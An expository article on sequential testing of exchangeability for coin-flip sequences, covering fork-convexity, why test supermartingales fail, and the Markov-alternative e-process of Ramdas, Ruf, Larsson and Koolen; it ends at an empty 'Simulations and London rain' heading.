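# Testing exchangeability as data arrive: the paper of Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen

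## Exchangeability and what it takes to test it as data arrive

A sequence of random observations is exchangeable if its probability distribution stays the same under any reordering. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) take the simplest case, an endless sequence of coin flips, and ask whether an observer can test for this property as the flips arrive and stop at any time. They show that the nonnegative supermartingale, the usual tool of sequential statistics, cannot detect any departure from exchangeability. The e-process, which is less constrained, can detect a large class of departures, and they give one in closed form. The four researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, the London School of Economics and the Dutch research institute CWI, and published the paper in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 2022.

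### Exchangeable sequences and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is exchangeable if, for every length $t$ and every permutation $\sigma$ of the first $t$ positions, $(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ has the same joint distribution as $(X_{\sigma(1)},\dots,X_{\sigma(t)})$. For coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this means that the probability of a string depends only on how many ones and zeros it contains, so 110, 101 and 011 are equally probable. Repeated flips of a single coin are exchangeable because they are IID (independent and identically distributed). If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, a string with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros has probability $p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}$, regardless of order.

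Exchangeability is the weaker of the two properties. In an example from Ramdas and colleagues, someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one that does so with probability 0.7, then flips the chosen coin forever. Any single flip is heads with probability one half, as with a fair coin. The flips are exchangeable because reordering a sequence of them doesn't change its probability, but they are not independent. If the first flip is heads, the chosen coin is more likely to be the 0.7 coin, so the chance of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.58. In the long run, either 30% or 70% of the flips are heads, with equal probability, whereas a fair coin gives 50%. The two coins would behave like a fair coin if the person chose between them again at random before every flip. The theorem about supermartingales depends on this difference between choosing once and choosing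 repeatedly.

De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips has this structure. For some probability distribution $\mu$ over biases,

$$Q(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_t=x_t)=\int_0^1 p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}\,\mu(dp).$$

Nature draws a bias $p$ from $\mu$ once, and flips that coin ever after.

It follows that we cannot tell from one sequence whether its source is IID or merely exchangeable. Someone observing the mixture of the 0.3-coin and the 0.7-coin sees the flips of only one coin, and cannot tell from them that the coin was chosen at random. Detecting the random choice would require restarting the whole experiment many times. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, therefore treat a test of exchangeability and a test of the IID assumption as the same thing.

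The theorem also implies that a test that is valid for all IID coins is valid for all exchangeable sequences, so one can design it with only the coins in mind. Let $A$ be the event that the test rejects, and suppose that $A has probability at most 5% under every IID coin. Under an exchangeable distribution, the probability of $A$ is an average of its probabilities under the coins, with weights from $\mu$, so it is also at most 5%.

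All this depends on the sequence having no fixed end. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, gives the example of 1,000 tosses with exactly 500 heads. No IID coin produces that count with probability above about 2.52%, so at the 5% level it is evidence against the IID assumption. It is not evidence against exchangeability, because a random shuffle of 500 heads and 500 tails is exchangeable and always gives that count. When observations arrive one by one, with no number fixed in advance, the sequence is potentially infinite. De Finetti's theorem then applies, as long as the exchangeability hypothesis covers all the flips that might still come.

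### What conformal prediction takes from the assumption

One practical reason to test exchangeability is conformal prediction, a method for putting error bounds around the output of any predictive model. It returns a set of values instead of a single value, and guarantees that the set contains the true value with a chosen probability, say 95%. The guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one produces large sets. However, the data must be exchangeable.

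The method gives every data point a score that is larger the worse the point fits the model. A common choice is the absolute error of the prediction. Suppose there are 19 past scores, from data not used to fit the model, and one new, unknown score. If all 20 are exchangeable, the largest is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions, so the new score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/20 (exactly 1/20 if ties cannot occur). The prediction set contains every value whose score would not exceed the largest past score. It misses the true value only when the new score exceeds all the past ones, so it contains the true value with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over past and new data together and is not guaranteed for any particular kind of case.

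Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general result in three steps. First, they rewrite coverage as a statement about the rank of the new score among all the scores. This step is arithmetic and holds for any list of numbers. Second, they show that exchangeable data yield exchangeable scores. Third, they use this to derive the probability of each rank. The second step fails when order matters. If a model's errors grow steadily with time, the newest score is always the largest, and the supposed 95% set never contains the true value.

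Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, and Saha and Ramdas observe that most theoretical results in machine learning rest on either exchangeability or the stronger IID assumption. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, concludes that anyone who deploys a predictor might want to monitor whether the new data remain IID, and retrain the predictor when they no longer are.

### Testing by betting

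The permutation test is an old way to test exchangeability when the sample size is fixed. The tester picks a statistic, such as the number of coin flips that match the previous flip, and computes it for the data and for every reordering of the data. The p-value is the share of reorderings whose statistic is at least as large as that of the original data. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is 5% or lower with probability at most 5%.

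Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a psychologist who recomputes a p-value as subjects come in and stops collecting data as soon as it reaches 0.05. Each p-value taken alone has a 5% error rate, but every look is another opportunity for a false alarm. The chance that at least one p-value falls to 0.05 or below, even if the hypothesis is true, is therefore typically higher than 5%. A sequential test at level 5% must keep the probability of ever rejecting a true hypothesis, over an unlimited run of data, to at most 5%.

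Betting offers a way to meet it. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true, and may never go into debt. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and each flip multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, wealth grows by about 8.6% per flip in the long run. At that rate it reaches 20 after about 36 flips. The two factors are the likelihood ratios 0.7/0.5 for heads and 0.3/0.5 for tails.

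The test rejects the hypothesis once the gambler's wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this ever happening when the hypothesis is true is at most 1/20. If the gambler stops betting on first reaching 20, average final wealth cannot exceed the initial 1, because no bet is favourable under the hypothesis. But if the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, those cases alone would contribute more than $20 \times 1/20 = 1$ to the average. The same argument gives a threshold of $1/\alpha$ for any error rate $\alpha$, and the guarantee holds however often anyone checks the wealth along the way.

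Ville's inequality can be loose, for instance when the bets lose money on average or when the data end at a known time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces it with an exact equation for a test supermartingale up to a fixed horizon. If a tester can compute the equation's terms, they can use a threshold below $1/\alpha$, which gives the test more power.

Ramdas and colleagues state their results in terms of filtrations and stopping times. A *filtration* is the record of what the observer knows at each time. In the data filtration, the record $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains all the flips $X_1,\dots,X_t$. A coarser filtration contains less, as when the observer learns the flips only in pairs. A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop that uses only this record. "Stop after three heads in a row" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the next tail" is not, because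 it requires knowledge of the future.

The *null* is the set of distributions under test, in this case all the exchangeable ones. A *test supermartingale* is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that starts at 1 and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le M_{t-1}$$

at every time $t$ and for every distribution $Q$ in the null. If the two sides are always equal, it is a test martingale. An *e-process* is a nonnegative process $E_t$ that satisfies

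$$\mathbb{E}_Q[E_\tau] \le 1$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ and every $Q$ in the null. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, because no choice of when to leave can turn a game of unfavourable bets into a favourable one. The converse is false. The argument for Ville's inequality used only the average wealth at the moment of stopping, so rejecting at $1/\alpha$ is just as safe with an e-process.

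The paper relies on the difference between these two conditions. A test supermartingale must not be expected to rise at any step, given any past. An e-process has to satisfy its bound only on average, as seen from the start. Suppose the first 100 flips are all heads. A coin with bias 0.01 produces that history with probability $10^{-200}$, yet under the supermartingale condition the next bet still must not be favourable under that coin, or under any other. In the e-process condition for the 0.01-coin, the same history is weighted by $10^{-200}$, so the process can grow very large along it without breaking the bound on the average. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as a process that, for each distribution in the null, lies below some martingale under that distribution, and the martingale can differ between distributions. In the data filtration, the stepwise condition prevents every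 test supermartingale for exchangeability from ever rising above 1, while the looser e-process condition allows a test that works.

### Departures that no test can find

No method can reliably detect every departure from exchangeability. Suppose the first flip of a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and every later flip with probability 0.2, all independently. The stream is not exchangeable, since it begins with heads then tails with probability 0.08 and with tails then heads with probability 0.18. But only the first flip has a different probability, and a single flip gives too little evidence to detect the difference reliably, however many flips follow.

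A test can barely detect the altered first flip in this example, which is again from Ramdas and colleagues. Compare the stream with one in which every flip has bias 0.2. The first flip in the altered stream has bias 0.1, so an initial head is half as probable as under the 0.2-coin and an initial tail is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable. The later flips behave identically in both streams, so no event is more than 1.125 times as probable in the altered stream as under the 0.2-coin. A test that rejects the 0.2-coin with probability at most 5% therefore rejects the altered stream with probability at most about 5.6%.

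The same difficulty arises with a coin whose bias changes once, after $n$ flips. A larger $n$ provides more evidence of the change, but the first $n$ flips may still happen to look like those that follow. No test can be *consistent*, that is, certain to reject eventually, against departures of this kind. Consistency is possible only if the alternative, the set of departures the test should detect, is restricted to those that keep producing evidence.

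Ramdas and colleagues choose Markov alternatives, in which the chance that the next flip is heads depends on the last flip. After the first flip, the stream is described by the probability $p_{1|1}$ of heads after heads and the probability $p_{1|0}$ of heads after tails. If they are equal, the flips are IID. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, half of all flips are heads in the long run, so the count of heads looks like a fair coin's, but runs of the same face last five flips on average, against two for a fair coin. This pattern continues throughout the stream, so evidence against exchangeability can keep accumulating. In a chain of order $k$, the next flip depends on the last $k$ flips.

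Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen choose Markov alternatives because they are relevant in practice and mathematically manageable, and they determine exactly which of these are also exchangeable. A Markov chain of any finite order is exchangeable only if its flips are IID or if every flip repeats the first. An unbroken run of heads is therefore no reason for a valid test to reject exchangeability, since a coin with heads on both sides would also produce it.

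## Why no supermartingale can detect a departure: fork-convexity

For coin flips, a few lines suffice to prove that test supermartingales are powerless. Suppose that a gambler has wealth $M$ after some history of flips, and that the next flip changes it to $M(1)$ on heads and $M(0)$ on tails. If the wealth is a test supermartingale for exchangeability, it must not grow on average under any coin:

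$$p\,M(1)+(1-p)\,M(0)\le M\quad\text{for every } 0<p<1.$$

Wealth is never negative, so the first term alone is at most $M$, which gives $M(1)\le M/p$. As $p$ tends to 1, this becomes $M(1)\le M$. The same argument for the second term, with $p$ tending to 0, gives $M(0)\le M$. Neither outcome can raise the wealth, so wealth that starts at 1 never exceeds 1. The test rejects only when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is above 1, so it never rejects.

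Past flips do not help the gambler, because the condition must hold for every coin after every history. The earlier bet against a fair coin, which multiplies wealth by 1.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails, violates the condition when heads has probability 0.7, because the average factor is then 1.16. The same argument works for dice if we let the probability of one face tend to 1.

Ramdas and colleagues prove the result with a longer argument, but it applies to any null hypothesis and identifies alternatives that no supermartingale for that null can detect.

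### Forking one law into another

The argument starts with two laws $Q$ and $Q'$, where a law is a probability distribution over whole sequences. In a *fork-convex combination*, the data follow $Q$ up to some time $s$. Given the first $s$ observations, they then continue as under $Q$ with probability $h$ and as under $Q'$ with probability $1-h$. The weight $h$ may depend on these observations.

A formula makes this precise. Let $Z_t$ and $Z'_t$ be the likelihood ratios of $Q$ and $Q'$ to a fixed reference law after $t$ observations. For coin flips the reference can be the fair coin, so that a coin with bias $p$ has $Z_t=2^t p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}$. The combination then has the likelihood ratio

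$$Z''_t=\begin{cases}Z_t, & t\le s,\\[2pt] h\,Z_t+(1-h)\,Z_s\,\dfrac{Z'_t}{Z'_s}, & t>s.\end{cases}$$

The product $Z_s Z'_t/Z'_s$ is the likelihood ratio for data that follow $Q$ for $s$ observations and $Q'$ from then on. If the history is impossible under $Q'$, so that $Z'_s=0$, the weight $h$ must be 1.

With $s=0$, $h$ has no data to depend on, and the fork is an ordinary mixture, like the single choice between the 0.3-coin and the 0.7-coin. Later forks allow much more than mixtures. If $h=0$ at time $s$, the coin changes after $s$ flips. If we fork before every flip with weight one half, we choose between the two coins anew each time, and the result is a fair coin.

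Weights that depend on the data can also create dependence between flips. Suppose the first flip uses the 0.3-coin, and each later flip uses the 0.3-coin after tails and the 0.7-coin after heads. Combining the two IID laws this way produces a Markov chain. The strings 110, 101 and 011 then have probabilities 0.063, 0.027 and 0.147, although exchangeability requires all three to be equal.

A set of laws is *fork-convex* if it contains every fork-convex combination of its members. The *fork-convex hull* of a set consists of all the laws that finitely many forks can produce from its members, and the closed hull also includes their limits. For coin flips, a sequence of laws converges if the probability of every finite string converges. The Markov chain above needs a fork at every flip, so it is one of these limits.

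### What survives a fork

If a process $L_t$ is a supermartingale under both $Q$ and $Q'$, it is also one under every fork-convex combination of the two. Up to time $s$, the data follow $Q$, so $L_t$ is a supermartingale by assumption. After time $s$, the expected next value is a weighted average of its expectations under $Q$ and $Q'$. Both are at most the current value, so the average is too.

The formal proof uses the fact that $L_t$ is a supermartingale under $Q$ exactly when $Z_tL_t$ is one under the reference law $R$. At any time $t>s$, the observer already knows $h$, $Z_s$ and $Z'_s$, so

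$$\mathbb{E}_R[Z''_tL_t\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}]\le hZ_{t-1}L_{t-1}+(1-h)\frac{Z_s}{Z'_s}Z'_{t-1}L_{t-1}=Z''_{t-1}L_{t-1}.$$

An e-process can lose its guarantee after a fork. One example is a process that starts at 1, equals 4 at time 2 if the first two flips are tails then heads, and is 0 otherwise. Under a coin with bias $p$, its expected value at time 2 is $4p(1-p)$, which is at most 1. Its expected value is also at most 1 at any other stopping time, so it is an e-process for every coin, and therefore for every exchangeable sequence. If a fork switches the bias from 0.1 on the first flip to 0.9 on the second, tails then heads has probability 0.81 and the expected value at time 2 is 3.24.

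This process gives a crude test of exchangeability at level 25%, which rejects if the first flip is tails and the second is heads. It has some power because it is not a supermartingale. After an initial tail it is at 0, and it can then rise to 4.

### The hull of the coins contains every law

Since the supermartingale property is preserved under one fork, it is preserved under any finite number of them. If $L_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale under each law in a convergent sequence, it is also one under the limit, by Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of nonnegative quantities. Every test supermartingale for a null is therefore also a test supermartingale for the closed fork-convex hull of that null. The resulting test rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every law in the hull, including those outside the null.

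Ramdas and colleagues prove that the closed fork-convex hull of the IID coins contains every probability law on binary sequences. The proof builds an arbitrary law $P$ one flip at a time. Suppose forks of IID coins have already produced a law that agrees with $P$ on the first $s$ flips. After each of the $2^s$ possible histories, $P$ assigns some probability to heads on the next flip. At time $s$, we fork to a coin with that bias, using a separate coin for each history. The new law agrees with $P$ on the first $s+1$ flips. (If the probability is 0 or 1, we use coins whose biases approach it.) Repeating this step gives a sequence of laws that converges to $P$, because the probability of any fixed string eventually stops changing.

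For any sequence of flips, the law that produces it with certainty belongs to the closed hull, so a test supermartingale for exchangeability is also a supermartingale under that law. Because the law has no randomness, the expected next value is the next value itself, which therefore cannot exceed the current one. This holds for every sequence, so the process never rises and has no power. The only test martingale for exchangeability is the constant 1.

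The result depends on the null including coins with extreme biases. Suppose that the null contained only coins with biases between 0.3 and 0.7. A gambler could then multiply wealth by $9/7$ on heads and $1/3$ on tails. The average factor is 1 under the 0.7-coin and smaller under all the others, so the bet is valid, and the gambler's wealth grows in the long run if heads come up 90% of the time. The closed hull of this smaller null contains only laws under which the probability of heads, given the past, always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A supermartingale can detect some laws outside this hull, but it still cannot detect the Markov chain that switches between the 0.3-coin and the 0.7-coin.

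### When a supermartingale can replace an e-process

Even if an e-process is not a supermartingale, there may be a test supermartingale that is always at least as large. The tester could use that supermartingale instead and would reject no later. When the null contains a single law, such a supermartingale always exists. The smallest one is the *Snell envelope*, whose value at time $t$ is the highest expected value of the e-process, given the data so far, over all rules for stopping at time $t$ or later.

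Ramdas and colleagues extend this idea to a null $\mathcal Q$ with many laws by taking the highest value over the laws as well:

$$L_t=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q,\ \tau\ge t}\mathbb{E}_Q[E_\tau\mid\mathcal F_t].$$

For data other than coin flips, the essential supremum, a technical variant, replaces the ordinary supremum. Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen prove that if $\mathcal Q$ is fork-convex and its laws have likelihood ratios to a common reference law, this *composite Snell envelope* is a supermartingale under every law in $\mathcal Q$. It starts at 1 or below, and no smaller supermartingale for $\mathcal Q$ dominates the e-process.

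Fork-convexity matters because the law that gives the highest value may differ from one history to the next. A fork can follow any law $Q$ up to time $t$ and then switch, after each history, to the best law for that history. If $\mathcal Q$ is fork-convex, the forked law is also in $\mathcal Q$, so the supremum that defines $L_{t-1}$ already includes it, and $L_t$ therefore cannot exceed $L_{t-1}$ on average.

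The IID coins are not fork-convex, and the construction fails for them. In the example that pays 4 for tails then heads, the supremum at the start is 1. After an initial tail, the expected payment under bias $p$ is $4p$, so the supremum is 4. After an initial head, the supremum is 0. With a fair coin, the average supremum at time 1 is therefore 2, twice the starting value.

Together, these results show that some test supermartingale dominates an e-process if and only if the e-process is valid under every law in the closed fork-convex hull of the null. A dominating supermartingale is valid on the whole hull, and so is anything below it. Conversely, if the e-process is valid on the hull, its composite Snell envelope over the hull is the required supermartingale. For exchangeability, an e-process that is valid on the whole hull can never exceed 1, so no test supermartingale dominates an e-process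 that has power against a departure.

### Other null hypotheses

A null that restricts each observation separately, given the past, is usually fork-convex, because switching from one permitted law to another partway through gives another permitted law. Exchangeability instead requires the unknown bias to stay the same throughout, and a fork can change it.

A known mean restricts each step separately. Suppose all observations lie between 0 and 1, and each has mean $\mu$ given the past. The set of such laws is fork-convex, and Ramdas and colleagues note that it is the closed fork-convex hull of the laws under which the observations are also independent. A gambler can test this null by multiplying wealth by $1+\lambda(X_t-\mu)$ at each step, and may choose $\lambda$ from past data as long as the factor cannot be negative. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor is 1.5 if the observation is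 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, and its average is 1 under every law in the null.

Clerico (2026) proves in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* that for every e-process for this null, some product of bets of this form is at least as large at every time and on every path, so the gambler loses nothing by using only these bets. To see why, plot the e-process's next value against a single observation. If that value averages at most 1 under every distribution with mean $\mu$, some straight line with height 1 at $\mu$ lies on or above the whole graph, and this line is the bet.

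Clerico settled the bounded-mean case in 2025. The new theorem covers any finite number of constraints on conditional means, for example a mean of zero together with a bound on the variance. When the data have finitely many possible values, it also covers any null that separately restricts the distribution of each observation given the past. It is an open question whether the theorem extends to infinitely many constraints.

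*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example, from the monitoring of autonomous systems. It studies models that specify, after each history, a set of possible distributions for the next state of an agent's environment. Under the null, the true distribution always lies in that set. If the sets are convex, the null is fork-convex, because a fork averages two permitted distributions for the next state. The composite Snell envelope then gives, for every monitor with a valid false-alarm rate, a betting monitor that raises the alarm no later.

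In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line of cells, and under the model a move to the right succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure then multiplies it by at most 0.995 on average. If wind raises the true probability to 0.95 and the agent always moves right, wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps. If the model allowed any probability from 0 to 1, no bet could make money, and the gambler would be in the same position as with exchangeable coins.

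Fork-convexity, the idea behind these models, was used in probability theory before it was used in testing. Gordan Žitković introduced it in 2002. Ramdas and colleagues relate it to Freddy Delbaen's m-stability, from the theory of risk measures, and to rectangularity, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced to describe the preferences of people who consider several probability distributions at once. Researchers in operations research later used rectangularity to plan decisions under uncertain probabilities, and Kurečka and colleagues apply the term to their models.

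Supermartingales also cannot detect departures from log-concavity. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as with the normal, exponential and logistic distributions. In *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity*, Gangrade, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2023) prove that every test supermartingale for the null that IID data have a log-concave density is almost surely nonincreasing. They prove the same for the smaller null of IID Gaussians with arbitrary mean and covariance.

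Gangrade and colleagues' proof also expands the null by forking. Switching from one Gaussian to another at each step produces independent observations with different distributions. Forks with constant weights produce mixtures of Gaussians, which can approximate any density. The closed hull therefore contains the law of every sequence of independent observations with densities. If the gambler's wealth would rise when the next observation fell in some small region, a distribution sufficiently concentrated there would make it rise almost every time, just as a coin with bias near 1 almost always lands heads. Gangrade and colleagues use an e-process instead and show that it is consistent against densities that a chosen estimator can approximate well enough.

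### Limits of the theorem

The theorem for coins concerns processes that depend only on the observed flips. A tester who adds outside randomness, for example by betting on a separate fair coin, can get a test martingale that sometimes rises above 1. This does not help detect a departure, because on average over the outside randomness, neither heads nor tails in the data can raise the wealth. The test therefore rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every law of the flips.

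The theorem also assumes the data filtration. With a coarser filtration, the supermartingale condition applies to fewer histories, and useful test martingales for exchangeability do exist.

The theorem rules out detection only by a supermartingale that is valid for all coins at once. Against any one coin, the gambler has many good bets, such as the likelihood ratio of a Markov chain to that coin, and an e-process can use a different bet for each coin.

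## The e-process that works, and what it detects

Ramdas and colleagues build their e-process up from a test of one coin against one alternative. Suppose the alternative is a stream that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, … with certainty. Its likelihood is 1 as long as the data alternate and 0 after the first deviation. While the data alternate, the likelihood ratio against a coin with bias $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}}.$$

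The ratio is a martingale under that coin, and rejecting when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ is the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Against a fair coin, the ratio doubles with every flip.

The tester does not know the bias, so the test has to be valid for every coin. The denominator therefore uses the coin that fits the data best. The likelihood $p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}$ is largest at $p=n_1/t$, the observed share of heads. With this maximum in the denominator, the ratio is 16 after four alternating flips and 28.9 after five, so a 5% test rejects at the fifth flip.

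The denominator comes from universal inference, a general method that Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) proposed in *Universal Inference* for models in which the usual likelihood ratio test has no known error rate. For a fixed sample, they use half of the data to choose a distribution from the alternative. On the other half, they divide that distribution's likelihood by the maximum likelihood under the null, and reject the null if the ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$. If the null is true, the maximum is at least as large as the likelihood of the true distribution, so the ratio is at most the likelihood ratio against the true distribution, whose expected value is at most 1.

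This guarantee holds without large samples or regularity conditions, but the method reduces power. Wasserman and colleagues simulated 200 observations to test a single Gaussian against a mixture of two, at the 10% level. Their test almost never rejected a true null, and it had reasonable power once the two means were more than two standard deviations apart. A bootstrap test had more power but no proven guarantee on its error rate. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) studies how conservative the method is in regular models.

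### A mixture over Markov chains

Real alternatives are less specific than perfect alternation. A first-order Markov chain has two unknown probabilities, $p_{1|0}$ for heads after tails and $p_{1|1}$ for heads after heads. Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen average the likelihood over all pairs of values, giving each probability $\theta$ the weight $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$, known as the Jeffreys prior. They do not assume that the true probabilities were drawn from this distribution. Any other weights would also give a valid test, but these give a closed formula and a small loss of evidence.

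Let $n_{1|0}$ be the number of times a 1 has followed a 0, and define $n_{0|0}$, $n_{0|1}$ and $n_{1|1}$ in the same way. With probability one half for each face on the first flip, the average likelihood is

$$J_t=\frac{1}{2\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(n_{0|0}+\frac12)\,\Gamma(n_{1|0}+\frac12)}{(n_{0|0}+n_{1|0})!}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(n_{1|1}+\frac12)\,\Gamma(n_{0|1}+\frac12)}{(n_{1|1}+n_{0|1})!},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The e-process is

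$$R_t=\frac{J_t}{(n_1/t)^{n_1}(n_0/t)^{n_0}}.$$

We can also compute $J_t$ one flip at a time, as a product of predictions. After a 0, the mixture predicts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{n_{1|0}+\frac12}{n_{0|0}+n_{1|0}+1},$$

which is the share of ones that have followed zeros so far, with half an observation added for each face. The same rule applies after a 1. Each new flip multiplies $J_t$ by the probability that the rule gave to it.

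The numerator has to be an average and the denominator a maximum. If the tester also maximised in the numerator, they would be choosing the chain after seeing the data, and the ratio could be large for IID flips by chance. If they averaged over coins in the denominator, the average would be smaller than the best-fitting coin's likelihood, and the ratio could be too large if that coin were the true one.

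### Why the test is valid

Suppose the flips come from a coin with bias $p$, and let $M_t^p$ be $J_t$ divided by that coin's likelihood. This is a likelihood ratio between two fixed laws, so it is a martingale under the coin. The denominator of $R_t$ is at least the coin's likelihood, so $R_t\le M_t^p$. For any stopping time $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}_p[M_\tau^p]\le 1.$$

The argument works for every $p$, so the tester does not need to know $p$. By de Finetti's theorem, the bound also holds for every exchangeable sequence.

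In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the first eight flips contain four moves from 0 to 1 and three from 1 to 0. The prediction rule gives the first flip probability $\frac12$, the moves from 0 to 1 probabilities $\frac12,\frac34,\frac56,\frac78$, and the moves from 1 to 0 probabilities $\frac12,\frac34,\frac56$. The product of these probabilities is about 0.0427. The best-fitting coin is fair and has likelihood $2^{-8}\approx0.0039$, so $R_8$, the ratio of the two, is about 10.9. $R_t$ rises to 18.1 after nine flips and 34.5 after ten, so a 5% test rejects at the tenth flip. The table compares $R_t$ with the martingales of three coins, and includes the case where the tenth flip breaks the pattern.

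| | After 8 flips | After 9 flips | After 10, if the tenth is 1 | After 10, if the tenth is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale of the 0.3-coin | 22.0 | 27.5 | 82.4 | 3.9 |
| Martingale of the fair coin | 10.9 | 19.1 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| Martingale of the 0.7-coin | 22.0 | 64.1 | 82.4 | 21.4 |
| $R_t$, the minimum over all coins | 10.9 | 18.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 |

$R_t$ is not a supermartingale, because its expected next value can be higher than its current one. In this example, $R_t$ is 18.1 after nine flips. Under a fair coin, its next value is 34.5 or 3.1 with equal probability, which averages 18.8. The fair coin's own martingale is 19.1 after nine flips and still averages 19.1 after ten. $R_t$ never exceeds that martingale, but it can rise on average at this step because it starts below it.

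### One martingale for each coin

A year before this work, the same four researchers published a paper whose title seems to contradict it. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, study e-processes that are admissible, meaning that no other e-process is always at least as large and sometimes larger. If the null contains a single law, an e-process is admissible exactly when it is a martingale under that law with initial expected value 1. If the null contains many laws, every admissible e-process is the minimum of a family of martingales, one for each law. (This requires the laws to have likelihood ratios to a common reference law, as all laws of coin flips do.)

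The two papers are consistent because the minimum does not have to be a supermartingale under any of the laws. For exchangeability, no useful process is a supermartingale under all coins at once, but $R_t$ is the minimum of the martingales $M_t^p$.

Any minimum of this kind is a valid e-process, but it can be a poor one. In an example from the 2020 paper, two laws agree on a stream of standard Gaussian observations and may differ on other data. If $S_t$ is the sum of the Gaussian observations, then $\exp(S_t-t/2)$ and $\exp(-S_t-t/2)$ are martingales under both laws. A tester who assigns one to each law and takes the minimum gets $\exp(-|S_t|-t/2)$, which never exceeds 1. Either martingale alone would also be a valid e-process, and it would always be at least as large as the minimum.

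Ramdas and colleagues also describe the e-process as a set of parallel games. A forecaster claims that the flips are exchangeable, and a skeptic asks to play a separate game against each coin, starting each with a wealth of 1. The same flips decide all the games. The forecaster agrees, provided that only the skeptic's worst game counts. After nine alternating flips, the skeptic has 64.1 in the game against the coin with bias 0.7, but only 18.1 in the worst game, which is against the coin with bias 4/9. A 5% test rejects exchangeability once the skeptic has at least 20 in every game.

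Equivalently, the tester keeps a list of plausible coins and rejects when the list is empty. A coin is on the list while its martingale is below 20. The tester may instead remove a coin permanently when its martingale first reaches 20. This version can reject slightly sooner, and it is still valid because the true coin stays on the list forever with probability at least 95%.

### How fast the evidence grows

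The mixture loses some evidence because it spreads its weight over all Markov chains. A bound from data compression, which goes back to Raphail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov, limits the loss to a factor of order $t$:

$$R_t\ge\frac{c}{t}\cdot\frac{\text{maximum likelihood of a Markov chain}}{\text{maximum likelihood of a coin}}$$

for some constant $c>0$. After ten alternating flips, the numerator designed for perfect alternation would have given 1,024 instead of 34.5, so the mixture loses a factor of about 30. This doubles the time to rejection from five flips to ten.

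If a Markov chain fits better than any coin, the ratio of maximum likelihoods grows exponentially, and a factor of $t$ matters little in the long run. Let $p$ be the long-run share of heads in a sequence, and let $p_{1|0}$ and $p_{1|1}$ be the shares of heads among the flips that follow tails and heads. Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen prove that, whenever these limits exist,

$$\frac{\ln R_t}{t}\to h(p)-(1-p)\,h(p_{1|0})-p\,h(p_{1|1}),$$

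where $h(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is the entropy of a flip with bias $q$, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The growth rate is therefore the reduction in unpredictability from knowing the previous flip. It is positive if $p_{1|0}$ and $p_{1|1}$ differ, and zero if they are equal. The theorem concerns individual sequences, so it makes no assumption about how the data arise.

For a chain with $p_{1|0}=0.4$ and $p_{1|1}=0.6$, half the flips are heads. The rate is $0.693-0.673=0.020$ nats per flip (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), so $R_t$ grows by about 2% per flip. Allowing for the loss from the mixture, a 5% test typically needs around 400 flips to reject. With probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the rate is 0.193 nats per flip, and about 30 flips are enough.

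The test is therefore consistent against every first-order Markov chain that is not IID and has no absorbing state (a face that repeats forever once it comes up). If heads were absorbing, the stream might be all heads, which is compatible with exchangeability. When the null is true, $R_t$ tends to 0 with probability one.

The bound from data compression also implies that the rate against first-order chains is optimal. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, proves a related result for IID data with finitely many possible values, when the null is a closed convex set of distributions. If a level-$\alpha$ test is certain to reject under a given alternative, its expected stopping time is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest relative entropy between the alternative and a member of the null. A Jeffreys-type mixture divided by the maximum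 likelihood under the null attains this bound as $\alpha$ tends to 0. The theorem does not cover Markov alternatives, but it supports the same approach of dividing an average likelihood over alternatives by the maximum likelihood under the null.

### Simulations and London rain

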